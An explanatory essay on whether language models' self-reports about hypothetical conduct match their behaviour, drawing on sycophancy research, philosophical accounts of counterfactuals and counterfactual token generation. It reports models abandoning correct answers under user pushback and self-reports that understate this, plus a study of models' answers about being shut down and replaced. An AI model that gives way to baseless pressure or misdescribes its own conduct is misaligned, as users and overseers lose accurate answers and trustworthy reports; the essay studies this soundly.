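# How language models answer hypothetical questions about their own dispositions

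## What a hypothetical question asks of a language model

People who use, build or study language models often ask them what they would do in situations that have not arisen, such as "If a user pushed back on your correct answer, would you abandon it?" Models often answer no. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in how many of 100 such situations it would abandon a correct answer, repeating the question for different exam subjects. It answered 0 for every subject. When they actually pushed back on its correct answers, it did abandon some of them, more often in some subjects than in others.

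The "no" is a self-report, meaning any output from a model about its own behaviour, values or tendencies. Developers and researchers would like to use self-reports as evidence, mainly because testing behaviour directly is slow and sometimes impossible. Blandfort and Pawar point out that behavioural tests cover only a small part of what a deployed model may encounter. Coverage is worst for long tasks in which the model uses tools or deals with several parties, because these are laborious to build and hard to measure faithfully. A self-report takes one short prompt and returns one number. The most resource-intensive method in their study sampled behaviour instead. A second model wrote 25 stand-in scenarios for each situation, the tested model went through each scenario twice in conversations of up to five user turns, and a grader model judged the transcripts.

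The ease of asking a model what it would do matters little when the model is also easy to run. Binder, Chua and colleagues concede this about the short exchanges they study in *Looking Inward*, a 2025 paper on whether models can predict their own outputs, where one could just run the model. Self-reports would therefore be most useful where nobody can check what the model does, and the evidence on whether to trust them has to come from other cases.

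### How a model produces an answer

*Can Large Language Models Think?* (Chalmers, 2023) defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of text and so predicts and generates continuations. Given "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", it gives "dog" a probability of more than 99%. The only text available to the model is its context, which consists of the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or tool results. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time. Because the draw is random, the same context can lead to different replies on different runs. Researchers therefore describe a model's conduct by a measured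 rate, which is how often it does something when they put it in the same situation many times.

The probabilities come from training. An algorithm first works through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until they favour the tokens that actually come next. Further training on conversations makes the replies of a helpful assistant much more likely than other continuations. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) likens this to role play, in which the helpful assistant is something like the default character and a user can prompt the model into a vast number of others. A model's persona is the character it presents, whether that character comes from training or from instructions in the context.

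Ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights. Within a conversation, the model can use earlier turns only because they are still in the context, and a new conversation starts without them. Shanahan adds that copies of a model serving different users at the same moment have no access to one another's memories. Some products save notes from old conversations and paste them into new ones, but the model reads these notes only as text in the context.

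On this picture, asking a model how it would respond to pushback and actually pushing back are two different inputs to the same weights. Binder and colleagues compare pairs of this kind. In one of their examples, the direct prompt asks whether a company should charge customers for software updates and offers two options. The hypothetical prompt quotes the direct prompt after the words "Suppose you were asked the following" and asks whether the model would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option. They ask about a property of the answer, rather than the answer itself, because a model could otherwise ignore the opening words and respond to the quoted prompt, and its "prediction" would be right for a trivial reason. A correct reply might be "A" to the first prompt and "yes" to the second, so the outputs differ even when the prediction is correct.

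The inputs differ more in the running example. One is a single sentence about a kind of event, while the other contains an exam question, an answer, and a user who insists on a different answer. The sentence also states that the model's answer is correct, which the exchange does not. During the exchange, the model has only its own answer and a user who disputes it, and a dispute can be a fair reason to look again. Binder and colleagues speculate that a model might handle such a difference by simulating its response internally and then identifying a property of the simulated response. That may happen in some cases, but text generation includes no step that compares the model's reply to the sentence with its replies in the exchange, so they can be inconsistent without any malfunction.

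### Checking the answer against behaviour

Researchers can measure whether a model's predictions about itself differ from its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar took 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. After the model answers a question, the user insists that another option is right. The measured rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons. Separately, they describe the situation to the model and ask it to predict the rate as a whole number from 0 to 100. They used 34 subjects to choose the details of the method and held back the other 23 for a final test. For each model, the final test gives 23 pairs, each consisting of a prediction $\hat{y}_i$ and a measured rate $y_i$ for subject $i$.

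Their main score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, with $\bar{\hat{y}}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator grows when subjects with above-average predictions also have above-average rates, and the denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise in a straight line with the measured rates, but the predictions can still be wrong. If a model abandons correct answers 10% of the time in law, 20% in medicine and 40% in history, but predicts 1%, 2% and 4%, the correlation is 1 even though each prediction is a tenth of the measured rate.

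If the correlation is 0, the predictions don't help, at least in any way a straight line can capture, to find the subjects where the model gives in more often. A correlation of 0.3 is only slightly better, since the predictions then account for about 9% of the variation between subjects (0.3 squared is 0.09). If both lists are roughly bell-shaped and you pick two subjects at random, the one with the higher prediction also has the higher measured rate about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

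The correlation is undefined for Llama-3.3-70B's string of zeros, because predictions that never vary make the denominator zero. Blandfort and Pawar count such cases as 0 because a constant answer gives no usable ordering. They measure accuracy about the level with the average size of the error and the average signed error, which is negative when a model understates. On the pushback test, the direct self-reports were 8 percentage points too low on average across the models. An answer of "never" can therefore be fairly close to the true level without indicating where the problem occurs.

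Measured rates are also noisy, which limits how well any predictor can score. If a model first answers 16 of the 20 questions correctly and its underlying rate of giving way is 20%, chance alone will typically shift the measured rate by about 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar simulate repeated measurements to estimate the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach, and they drop combinations of model and test where it is below about 0.71. Without that step, a low score could mean either that the model had nothing useful to report or that there was no stable pattern to predict.

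### What the question leaves open

Correlating a model's answers with its behavior treats "no" as a forecast, but "no" can also express a decision or a norm. An official who says she would not take a bribe is announcing a decision, and it would be odd for her to reply that officials in her position take bribes 4% of the time. As a norm, "no" means that a good assistant does not drop a correct answer because somebody is annoyed. If the model often drops correct answers for this reason, the forecast is false, but the norm can still hold. Such behavior would also break a decision without showing that the model never made one, although a new session starts without any decision made in an earlier one.

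Wording can push a model towards one reading. A request for a number out of 100 suggests a forecast, since norms are rarely stated as percentages. Blandfort and Pawar also tried adding a sentence that asked how the model would actually act, rather than what the questioner might want to hear. For each test, they kept the version that predicted better during development. Direct self-reports still had an average correlation of only +0.04 across nine behavioural tests. A low correlation could mean that a model has little information about its own conduct. It could also mean that the model's answer wasn't a forecast, since one added sentence may not be enough to change how it interprets the question.

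It is also unclear what "you" refers to. Shanahan lists several things that "I" might refer to when a model outputs it, including the trained weights with their architecture, the running process, and a single conversation. Usage shifts between these senses. If a model says that it is still learning and that the current conversation will help it improve, "I" must refer to something that outlasts the conversation, because any such learning would happen later, in further training. If a user quotes something from another window and the model denies having said it, the denial makes sense only if "I" is limited to the current conversation. Shanahan does not think anyone has to choose one sense, since context sometimes settles which is meant and sometimes leaves it ambiguous. Chalmers does choose one in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that people talk to virtual entities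 tied to conversation threads, not to abstract models or pieces of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends two views that give the persona a larger role. On one of them, a single conversation can contain different minds in turn if the active persona changes.

For the running example the choice decides which rate would make the "no" a good forecast. If "you" means the weights, the relevant exchanges include those in which a user has told the model to play a coward. If it means the default persona, those drop out. If it means this conversation, the test is to copy the transcript, push back at the end of it, and repeat, which is easy to do with text. (Whether any of these candidates can have a disposition, a tendency that exists even when nothing triggers it, is a further matter.)

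A model's answer to a hypothetical question can depend heavily on what it takes "I" to refer to, which the question may leave undefined. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, observe that the public documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave also leave the boundary of the self open. They trained five open-weight models on statements of what "I" refers to, with no preferences or intentions in the training text. Then they proposed to shut down the model's current deployment and hand its work to an identical one running elsewhere. Models trained to identify with their weights approved in 74% of answers, compared with 11% for models trained to identify with one running process. The experiment recorded choices in described scenarios, not real conduct.

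The situation is also underspecified. "Pushed back" might mean a bare "are you sure?", a rival answer, an argument or an insult, after one turn or after ten, under a system prompt that instructs the model to defer to customers or to hold its ground. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticizes benchmarks for each choosing their own conditions and keeping them fixed. It cites an older experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Such figures do not generalize well. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports how often three small open models gave wrong answers under pressure to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Pushback with no content flipped 38.6% of these answers for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B.

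*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that the kind of pushback matters. It tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replays. Each replay contains a question, an answer already given, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. A matching replay leaves out the user's line, so the difference between the two isolates its effect. On 240 short moral cases, the paper compared users who state the opposite verdict with users who only dispute the one given. How models ranked in their response to one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to how they ranked for the other, with an average correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of switching by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, 21.7 points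 against 13.1. The two kinds of pushback differ less in their effects when the model has to re-answer with a yes or no, so the difference depends partly on the answer format. The effect also depends on how settled the model was beforehand. The opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points over all the cases, and by 91.7 on the ten where its repeated answers had been most divided.

Switching answers can be justified. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer when the user has offered no new information from correcting a wrong answer on evidence. Huang and Zhang found that models differed in this way on arithmetic problems, where answers can be scored as right or wrong. When presented with an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones, mostly in replies that visibly reworked the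 calculation, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The running example stipulates that the model's answer is correct, so switching would not be a correction. But it does not specify who is pushing back, in what words, or what came before, and a model can hold firm in one such exchange and give way in the next.

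## How "would" statements depend on the possibilities in view

"If a user pushed back on my correct answer, I would keep it" is what philosophers call a counterfactual, a conditional about a hypothetical possibility. (The name is a little misleading, because the "if" part can be true, and users do push back.) The sentence doesn't specify which user pushes back or how, yet people use sentences like it all the time and usually understand one another. Philosophers and linguists disagree about how this works. Their examples involve parties, matches and coins, but applied to this sentence, the dispute is about in which of the many possible exchanges the model must keep its answer for the sentence to be true.

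The modern discussion goes back to Nelson Goodman (1947). "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of a dry match in an ordinary room, but "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false. Speakers evidently take some background facts for granted, such as the presence of oxygen, and Goodman found no way to say which ones without relying on further counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), most theorists now think the answer depends on the conversation. In an example from W. V. Quine, people imagine Caesar in command during the Korean War. If they have been discussing his brutality, it sounds natural to say that he would have used the atom bomb. If they have been discussing his weapons, it sounds better to say that he would have used catapults, even if nobody's opinion of Caesar has changed.

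### Closest situations

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed what is probably still the most popular analysis of "would" statements among philosophers. On this analysis, "if A were the case, C would be the case", written $A > C$, is true when C holds in the possible situations where A holds but that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. (Both call these situations possible worlds, meaning complete ways that everything could have been.) If someone asks what would have happened had a glass fallen, we ignore situations in which a wizard has made the glass indestructible, because they depart from reality more than the question requires.

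On Lewis's version, $A > C$ is true if some situation with both A and C is closer to the actual one than any situation with A but without C. It is also trivially true if A holds in no possible situation. In many cases there is a set of closest A-situations, and the condition then means that C holds in all of them. Lewis did not want to assume that such a set always exists. For example, there may be no closest situation in which a given line is more than an inch long, because for any length above an inch, there is another that is closer to an inch.

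Stalnaker's version picks out exactly one closest A-situation and makes $A > C$ true if C holds in it. The difference matters when situations seem to tie. Take a fair coin that nobody flips. A flip that lands heads seems no further from reality than a flip that lands tails. For Lewis, this makes "if I had flipped it, it would have landed heads" false, because C fails in some of the closest situations, and the sentence about tails is false for the same reason. Stalnaker does not allow ties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains, ruling them out goes together with a principle called conditional excluded middle:

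$$(A > C) \lor (A > \neg C)$$

On Stalnaker's view, either the coin would have landed heads or it would not have, but he need not say which. He later proposed that when nothing settles which situation is closest, neither statement is true or false on its own. The full "either/or" statement is still true, because it holds however the tie is broken.

Closeness has to count some kinds of resemblance more than others. Kit Fine (1975) imagined that President Nixon had a button that could launch nuclear missiles. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. But a situation in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch resembles our peaceful world much more than one with a nuclear war does. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what matters for closeness. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, then matching the actual course of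 events perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The short circuit requires a small violation and gains only approximate resemblance, so the situation with the war is closer.

Other cases don't fit the ranking. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" sounds right, though it relies on how the coin landed, a particular fact that came after your decision. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases. We can apply the analysis once we know which situations are close, but our sense of what is close comes partly from our judgements about counterfactuals.

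### Sobel sequences and their reversal

The best-known evidence for the analysis consists of Sobel sequences, which Lewis named after the philosopher Howard Sobel. Someone planning a party might say of a friend:

> If she came, it would be fun. If she and her ex came, it would not.

This sounds sensible, and both sentences are true on the closest-situations analysis. In the closest situations where she comes, her ex stays at home and everybody enjoys the evening. Situations where they both come are further away, and in the closest of those they quarrel. The speaker can continue with "but if they both came and had made up, it would be fun", which concerns situations that are further away still.

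An older and simpler analysis, the strict conditional, seems to get this wrong. It says that a "would" statement $A > C$ is true if C holds in every situation where A holds, within some set of possible situations called the domain. Every situation in which she and her ex both come is one in which she comes, so if the party is fun in every situation where she comes, it is also fun when her ex comes too. In symbols, $A > C$ would guarantee $(A \land B) > C$, an inference known as antecedent strengthening. The two sentences about the party could then both be true only if the domain contained no situation where she and her ex both come. Lewis and Stalnaker took examples of this kind to refute the strict analysis.

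The linguist Irene Heim noticed what happens if the speaker reverses the order:

> If she and her ex came, it would not be fun. If she came, it would be fun.

Now the speaker seems to have forgotten something, and a listener wants to ask, "But what if he comes with her?" The closest-situations analysis alone does not predict this reaction, since it makes both sentences true in either order. Reversed sequences, also called Heim sequences, have been the main test for theories of "would" ever since.

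### Mentioning a possibility enlarges the domain

Kai von Fintel (2001) and Anthony Gillies (2007) used the reversed order to revive the strict analysis. In their version, the domain of possibilities can change during a conversation. A "would" sentence presupposes that its "if" part is true in at least one situation in the domain. If there is no such situation, cooperative listeners expand the domain to include one.

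At the start of the party conversation, the domain includes situations where the friend comes alone but none where her ex comes. "If she came, it would be fun" is true because the party is fun in every situation in the domain where she comes. No situation in the domain fits "If she and her ex came, it would not", so the listeners add situations where both come and quarrel. The second sentence is true in this larger domain. The two sentences don't conflict because they are about different domains.

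In the reversed order, the speaker mentions the ex first, so the listeners immediately add situations with quarrels to the domain. When the speaker then says "if she came, it would be fun", the domain already includes situations where she comes, so it doesn't have to change, and the quarrels remain. In some of the situations where she comes, the party is not fun, so the sentence is false. On this account, antecedent strengthening is valid as long as the domain stays the same. The original sequence looks like a counterexample only because the domain grows halfway through.

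Words like "ever" and "any" provide some further evidence for antecedent strengthening. We can say "I doubt Ann ever saw any movies" but not "I believe Ann ever saw any movies". Many linguists think these words need a setting where a general claim implies more specific ones, as doubting that Ann is at the movies implies doubting that she is there eating popcorn. They are also fine after "if", as in "If Ann had ever seen any movies, she would have eaten popcorn", which is what one would expect if antecedent strengthening were valid. But they also appear in questions and after superlatives, which don't support such inferences. Sennet and Fisher (2026), in *Sobel-esque Sequences*, object that von Fintel's explanation would allow the words in places where speakers reject them, and say that most of their criticisms apply to Gillies too.

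Another difficulty is specifying which situations the listeners add. If they added every situation where the friend and her ex come, they would include some where the pair have made up, and "it would not be fun" would be false. Defenders usually say that listeners add only the closest ones. This gives the right result, but it relies on closeness again and so brings back the problems from the Nixon's button example.

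Judgements of probability are harder to explain. The natural answer to how likely the unflipped coin would have been to land heads is 50%. On the strict analysis, the answer should be 0%, because a flip does not guarantee heads. Lewis's treatment of ties has the same consequence. Stalnaker's allows an answer of 50%, since one can be 50% confident that the single closest flip would have landed heads. Similarly, if the ex tags along one time in ten, the probability that the party would be fun if the friend came seems to be about 90%, even just after someone has mentioned the ex. If mentioning him had made the sentence plainly false, the probability should drop to zero.

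### True but irresponsible to assert

Sarah Moss (2012) keeps the closest-situations analysis and looks for the problem in the act of assertion. She compares the reversed sequence with a conversation at a zoo that contains no "would". Someone looks at what seems to be a zebra and says, "That animal was born with stripes." A companion replies that cleverly painted mules are not born with stripes. It then sounds wrong for the first speaker to repeat the claim, because the reply has raised a possibility that the speaker cannot rule out, even though it has not changed how the animal was born.

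Moss's explanation is that it is irresponsible to assert something that conflicts with a salient possibility unless the speaker can rule that possibility out. A possibility is salient when the conversation has raised it and speakers can no longer ignore it. Suppose that in the closest situations where the friend comes, her ex stays home. Then "if she came, it would be fun" is true both before and after someone mentions the ex. But once he has been mentioned, the speaker has to consider that he might have come with her. A speaker who can't rule this out should not make the claim, even if it is true.

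On this explanation, a reversed sequence should sound fine when the speaker can rule out the possibility. Moss gives such a case. John lost his nerve and didn't propose to Mary. A friend knows what Mary would have answered but has promised not to reveal it. The friend says that if John had proposed and Mary had said yes, he would have been very happy, and then that if John had proposed, he would have been very unhappy. The listener works out that Mary would have refused. On von Fintel's account, the friend's first remark should have added happy outcomes to the domain and made the second remark false.

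The account has more trouble explaining what people do after a challenge. When someone says "But what if her ex came too?", a speaker often responds with "You're right, it wouldn't necessarily be fun", which sounds like giving up the claim itself. Moss has to say that the speaker may be retracting something true. This is not absurd, because people at the zoo might also retract a true claim about the stripes. But if so, a retraction is poor evidence about which "would" statements are true.

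### Relevance and nearness

Karen Lewis (2018) agrees with Moss that the closest-situations analysis can survive, but she thinks that whether the sentence is true can change. On her view, closeness depends on relevance to the conversation as well as on similarity. Suppose the host is deciding whether to invite the friend, and the ex often turns up wherever she goes. Once somebody points this out, situations with the ex count as just as close as those without him, and "if she came, it would be fun" is false. If the ex has moved to another continent and someone brings him up as a joke, the host can correctly reply, "Sure, but if she came, it would be fun." Mentioning a possibility has an effect only if the speakers treat it as relevant. This explains why some reversed sequences sound fine, but we can predict little from the account until we know what the speakers consider relevant, and often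 the best evidence for that is which sentences they accept.

Moss has since returned to the problem with an account that combines parts of these views. She uses judgements of probability to argue against the earlier accounts, and she models the context sensitivity of "would" on the word "nearby" instead of "every". Speakers can use "every bottle is empty" to talk about the bottles on this table, or any other group they have in mind, whereas "nearby" depends on a distance. If a shop two miles away counts as nearby, a shop one mile away in the same town does too, even if nobody was thinking of it. Speakers can also disagree about how near is near enough, or leave it vague, without having a particular list of shops in mind. If "would" works like this, raising a remote possibility extends the distance that counts as near, so every closer possibility counts too.

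### Chance and scepticism about "would"

All these accounts assume that many ordinary "would" statements are true at least until someone raises an awkward possibility. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, denies this. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, starts with "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally". According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that all the air molecules in the office would tunnel outside. So if I were in my office, there would be some chance of the air leaving. It seems to follow that if I were in my office, the air might leave. But if the air might leave, it isn't true that I would breathe normally. Almost any ordinary counterfactual is open to an argument of this form, because there is nearly always some small chance of a different outcome. (For language models the chance is often much larger, because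 of the random draw of tokens.)

For Hájek, the statement about breathing was false even before anyone mentioned tunnelling, and the physics only helps us see that. Karen Lewis replied in 2016 that speakers who talk about breathing in an office implicitly exclude tunnelling as irrelevant, so the statement is true in their conversation. Critics ask whether it is also true in that conversation that there would be some chance of the air leaving. If it is not, the reply contradicts physics. If it is, the reply has to explain why the air would have a chance of leaving and yet it would be wrong to say that it might leave. This oddity about "might" is a drawback, but it could be worth accepting, since the alternative is that nearly everything people say with "would" is false.

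Views like Hannes Leitgeb's, which count $A > C$ as true whenever C would be very likely given A, avoid the problem but conflict with another attractive principle, that if B would happen and C would happen, then both would happen. For example, if organisers cancel a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one guaranteed winner, the probability that any given ticket would have lost is 99.9%. If that is enough for truth, then ticket 1 would have lost, ticket 2 would have lost, and so on. By the principle, every ticket would have lost, which is impossible. Requiring a probability of 100% avoids this result but leads back to Hájek's conclusion.

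Hájek's scepticism about "would" statements does not extend to statements about chance. "If she came, there would be a 90% chance of it being fun" can be true even if "If she came, it would be fun" is false. On the analysis he favours, the statement about chance is true when the chance of fun, given that she comes, was 90% shortly before it was settled whether she would. A question that asks a model for a number out of 100, like the one Blandfort and Pawar used, therefore has a correct answer even for a sceptic about "would". But when a yes-or-no question asks what a model would do, a sceptic will regard both "I would keep it" and "I would abandon it" as false if either could happen.

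### Which possibilities come to mind

People can't check every possible situation before they speak, so they work from the few that occur to them. Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman (2019) reviewed research on how people select possibilities and concluded that the possible actions people consider by default are likely and generally valuable. They suggest that the habit comes from decision-making, where ignoring improbable or bad options saves effort, and that it carries over to other tasks, such as judging causes or moral responsibility.

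This theory is about how people think, which is separate from whether a "would" statement is true. A host looking forward to a friend's visit may never think of her ex, who is unpleasant to imagine, and so may feel sure that the party would be fun. But if the ex in fact goes everywhere with her, the closest situations where she comes include him, and the host is wrong. Conversely, someone who has just watched a film about a burst dam may find it hard to stop picturing a flood at the party, but that doesn't make it false that the party would be fun. Even on von Fintel's view, the domain changes because of what speakers say and listeners accept, so a private thought doesn't affect it.

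### The running example as a Sobel sequence

The same pattern arises if a model describes its own behaviour as follows:

> If a user pushed back on my correct answer, I would keep it. If a user pushed back and quoted a forged textbook passage, I would abandon it.

Suppose a model usually keeps its correct answer when a user merely disagrees, but usually gives way when the user supports the disagreement with a convincing forged passage. Suppose also that mere disagreement is closer to the actual situation than forgery is. If the model says "If a user pushed back on my correct answer, I would keep it" and then adds that it would give way to a forged passage, the addition sounds like a helpful qualification. If the model mentions the forged passage first, the claim that it would keep its answer sounds careless, and accounts differ about why the order matters.

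| Account | "I would keep it", said at the start | "I would keep it", said after the forgery has come up |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker; David Lewis | True | True, with no explanation of why it sounds wrong |
| Von Fintel; Gillies | True | False, because the domain now includes forgeries |
| Moss (2012) | True | True, but irresponsible to assert unless the speaker can rule out a forgery |
| Karen Lewis | True | False if forgeries are relevant to the conversation, otherwise true |
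| "Would" modelled on "nearby" (Moss's later view) | True if the standard of nearness covers only mere disagreement | False if the standard has stretched to cover forgeries |
| Hájek | False, since there is some chance of giving way | False for the same reason |

Stalnaker's and David Lewis's verdicts depend on mere disagreement being a closer possibility than a forged passage. If the two are equally close, perhaps because the model is a tutor whose students often paste in invented sources, then "I would keep it" and "I would abandon it" are both false for David Lewis. Stalnaker still holds that the model either would or would not keep its answer, although there may be no fact about which. For Karen Lewis, the tutor's students make forgeries relevant, but a tester who only wants to know how the model responds to a bare "are you sure?" can set them aside.

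The choice between accounts also affects how to interpret a model that changes its answer. Suppose it says "I would keep it", the tester brings up forged passages, and the model now says "I might not". On von Fintel's account both answers can be correct, because they concern different sets of possibilities. On Moss's 2012 account the original answer may still be true, and the model has only become more cautious about asserting it. On Hájek's account the original answer was wrong. The change alone does not show that the model has contradicted itself. A tester can check by specifying the same kind of pushback both times.

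## What makes a claim about a model's hypothetical output true

Nobody can put a person through the same situation twice with one detail changed, but a tester can come close to this with a language model. The tester can copy a conversation up to the model's correct answer, add an objection and run the model hundreds of times. The tester can also change one line and keep the rest the same.

Such runs show, within sampling error, how likely the model is to give way in one fully written-out context. If the true rate is 5%, 100 runs will typically give a figure within about 2 percentage points of it. Ruling out rare behaviour takes more runs, because a model that never gave way in 100 runs could still do so up to about 3% of the time. The result also depends on settings such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours likely tokens. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic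 Causal Models*, Beckers treats the same weights at two temperatures as, in effect, two different models.

The condition "If a user pushed back on your correct answer" fits a huge number of contexts, so someone has to decide which ones to test the model in and how much each should count.

### Contexts and weights

We can write the rate at which a model does something in a described situation as a weighted average:

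$$R(A \mid S, D) = \sum_{c \in D} w(c)\, p(A \mid S, c)$$

Here $A$ is the act, such as abandoning a correct answer, and $S$ is the situation in the question, such as pushback from a user. The domain of possibilities, $D$, is the set of contexts that count as cases of $S$. Each context $c$ has a weight $w(c)$, and the weights sum to 1. A tester can estimate $p(A \mid S, c)$, the probability of the act in context $c$, by running the model.

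Suppose a model abandons correct answers 5% of the time when the user simply disagrees, 30% when the user claims expertise, and 80% when the disagreement comes at the end of a long friendly conversation.

| Contexts in $D$ | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pushback only | 5% | 5% |
| All three, weighted 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 | 4% + 4.5% + 4% | 12.5% |
| All three, weighted equally | (5% + 30% + 80%) / 3 | about 38% |

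The model behaves identically in all three rows. In the middle row, long friendly conversations make up only one in twenty cases but contribute almost a third of the total, so a tester who leaves them out as too rare to matter will get a rate that is much too low.

The ranking of two models can also reverse from one context to another. A second model that gave way 10% of the time in every context would do worse than the first on plain pushback and better in the other two rows. Which of the two is more likely to abandon a correct answer therefore has no definite answer until the context is specified.

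The purpose of the question can help determine the weights. A developer who wants to know how often users will talk the model out of correct answers should weight each context by how often it occurs in real conversations. Those frequencies are also facts, but running the model does not reveal them, and they change when the users change. They also depend partly on the model. A curt model may have few long, friendly conversations, because its own replies are part of them. A benchmark that averages over its scenarios weights them equally, whether or not its designers considered the weighting. Someone worried about manipulation might reasonably put all the weight on the context where the model does worst.

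The formula also lets us restate the dispute about salient possibilities. On von Fintel's account, a tester who brings up friendly conversations adds them to $D$. The rate can then rise from 5% to 38% without any change in the model, and both figures can be correct.

### Questions about one particular reply

Some hypothetical questions are about something the model has already done. Suppose a user objects without giving a reason, and the model keeps its answer. The user then asks, "Would you have given way if I had told you I was a professor?" A tester can add that claim to the objection, rerun the model many times, and report that it gives way in 30% of runs. But the user may want to know whether that particular reply would have been different.

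*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes this difference using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. An intervention changes something and samples new outputs independently of any earlier output. A counterfactual, in Pearl's narrower sense, is what would have happened on the original occasion if that thing had been different. To work it out, we have to carry over whatever else was true on that occasion, including the result of the random draw.

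If there is no randomness or anything else hidden, there is nothing to carry over from the actual run. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that the counterfactual question then becomes the same as the interventional one. A language model at temperature 0 nearly meets this condition, because the program always takes the most likely token, and everyone in this debate accepts that a fresh run then answers both questions.

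The running example doesn't raise the problem either, because it concerns pushback in general rather than a particular reply. Prediction experiments usually concern fresh runs too. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), one model predicts how another will answer a changed question, and the instructions state that the other model receives the original and changed questions in separate calls.

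### Replaying the random draw

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, propose a way to answer the question about one particular reply. They separate the random part of text generation from the rest, record it, and use it again with the changed text. Their method relies on the Gumbel-max trick, which selects the next token $T$ as follows:

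$$T = \arg\max_{t}\,\big[\log P(t) + U_t\big]$$

For every token $t$ in the vocabulary, the program takes the logarithm of its probability $P(t)$ and adds a random number $U_t$, the noise. It outputs the token with the largest total. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, in which about nine draws in ten fall between −1.1 and 3. With this distribution, the program selects each token $t$ with probability exactly $P(t)$. All the randomness is in the noise, so the probabilities and the noise together determine the output.

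Suppose the model must begin its reply with either "No", and then keep its answer, or "Sorry", and then give in. At the invented rates above, the probability of "Sorry" is 5% after plain pushback and 30% after a claim of expertise. Let the noise on this occasion be 0.20 for "No" and 2.00 for "Sorry".

| User's line | Total for "No" | Total for "Sorry" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pushback | log 0.95 + 0.20 = 0.15 | log 0.05 + 2.00 = −1.00 | "No" |
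| Claim of expertise | log 0.70 + 0.20 = −0.16 | log 0.30 + 2.00 = 0.80 | "Sorry" |

With this noise, the model said "No" to plain pushback but would have said "Sorry" to a professor. With noise of 0.90 for "No" and 0.30 for "Sorry", it would have said "No" to both. In about 26% of the cases where the model says "No" to plain pushback, it would have said "Sorry" to a professor. When it says "Sorry" to plain pushback, it would always have said "Sorry" to a professor too.

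The second result follows from counterfactual stability, which means that the output can change only to a token whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. Going from plain pushback to claimed expertise multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by six and lowers that of "No", so a "Sorry" cannot turn into a "No".

Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on a story that Llama 3 8B-Instruct had written about a Captain Lyra. They changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the old noise, it matched the original for a while before diverging, and the captain found her lost love instead of ending up alone. In a larger test, they changed one token in each of 2,000 replies, twice per reply. On average, the continuations with the old noise were closer to the original text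 than those with new noise.

Their method requires a program that records the state of its random number generator at each step. Ravfogel and colleagues instead start from finished text and draw noise at random from the values that would have produced it. Because many values would have produced the same text, this gives a range of possible counterfactual texts rather than a single one.

### Is there a fact about the draw?

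Beckers objects that these methods represent a system that works by chance as a deterministic one with hidden noise. There are many ways to do this, and they can give the same rates but different individual replies.

In the example, a different program could draw a number between 0 and 1. After plain pushback, it outputs "Sorry" if the number is above 0.95. After a claim of expertise, it outputs "Sorry" if the number is below 0.30. This program also outputs "Sorry" 5% and 30% of the time, but whenever it does so after plain pushback, it would not have done so if the user had claimed to be a professor. The Gumbel-max program always would have. No number of fresh runs can show which program is right, because both produce the same rates. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their choice by its simplicity and its precedents in research on human decisions.

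People who build and use a language model treat its random draws as pure chance and don't care how the program imitates it. Computers generally use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed procedure computes from a starting value such as the time of day. Beckers argues that if we took this procedure into account, the answer would depend on irrelevant details. What the model would have said to a different prompt on Tuesday could differ completely from what it would have said to that prompt on Wednesday.

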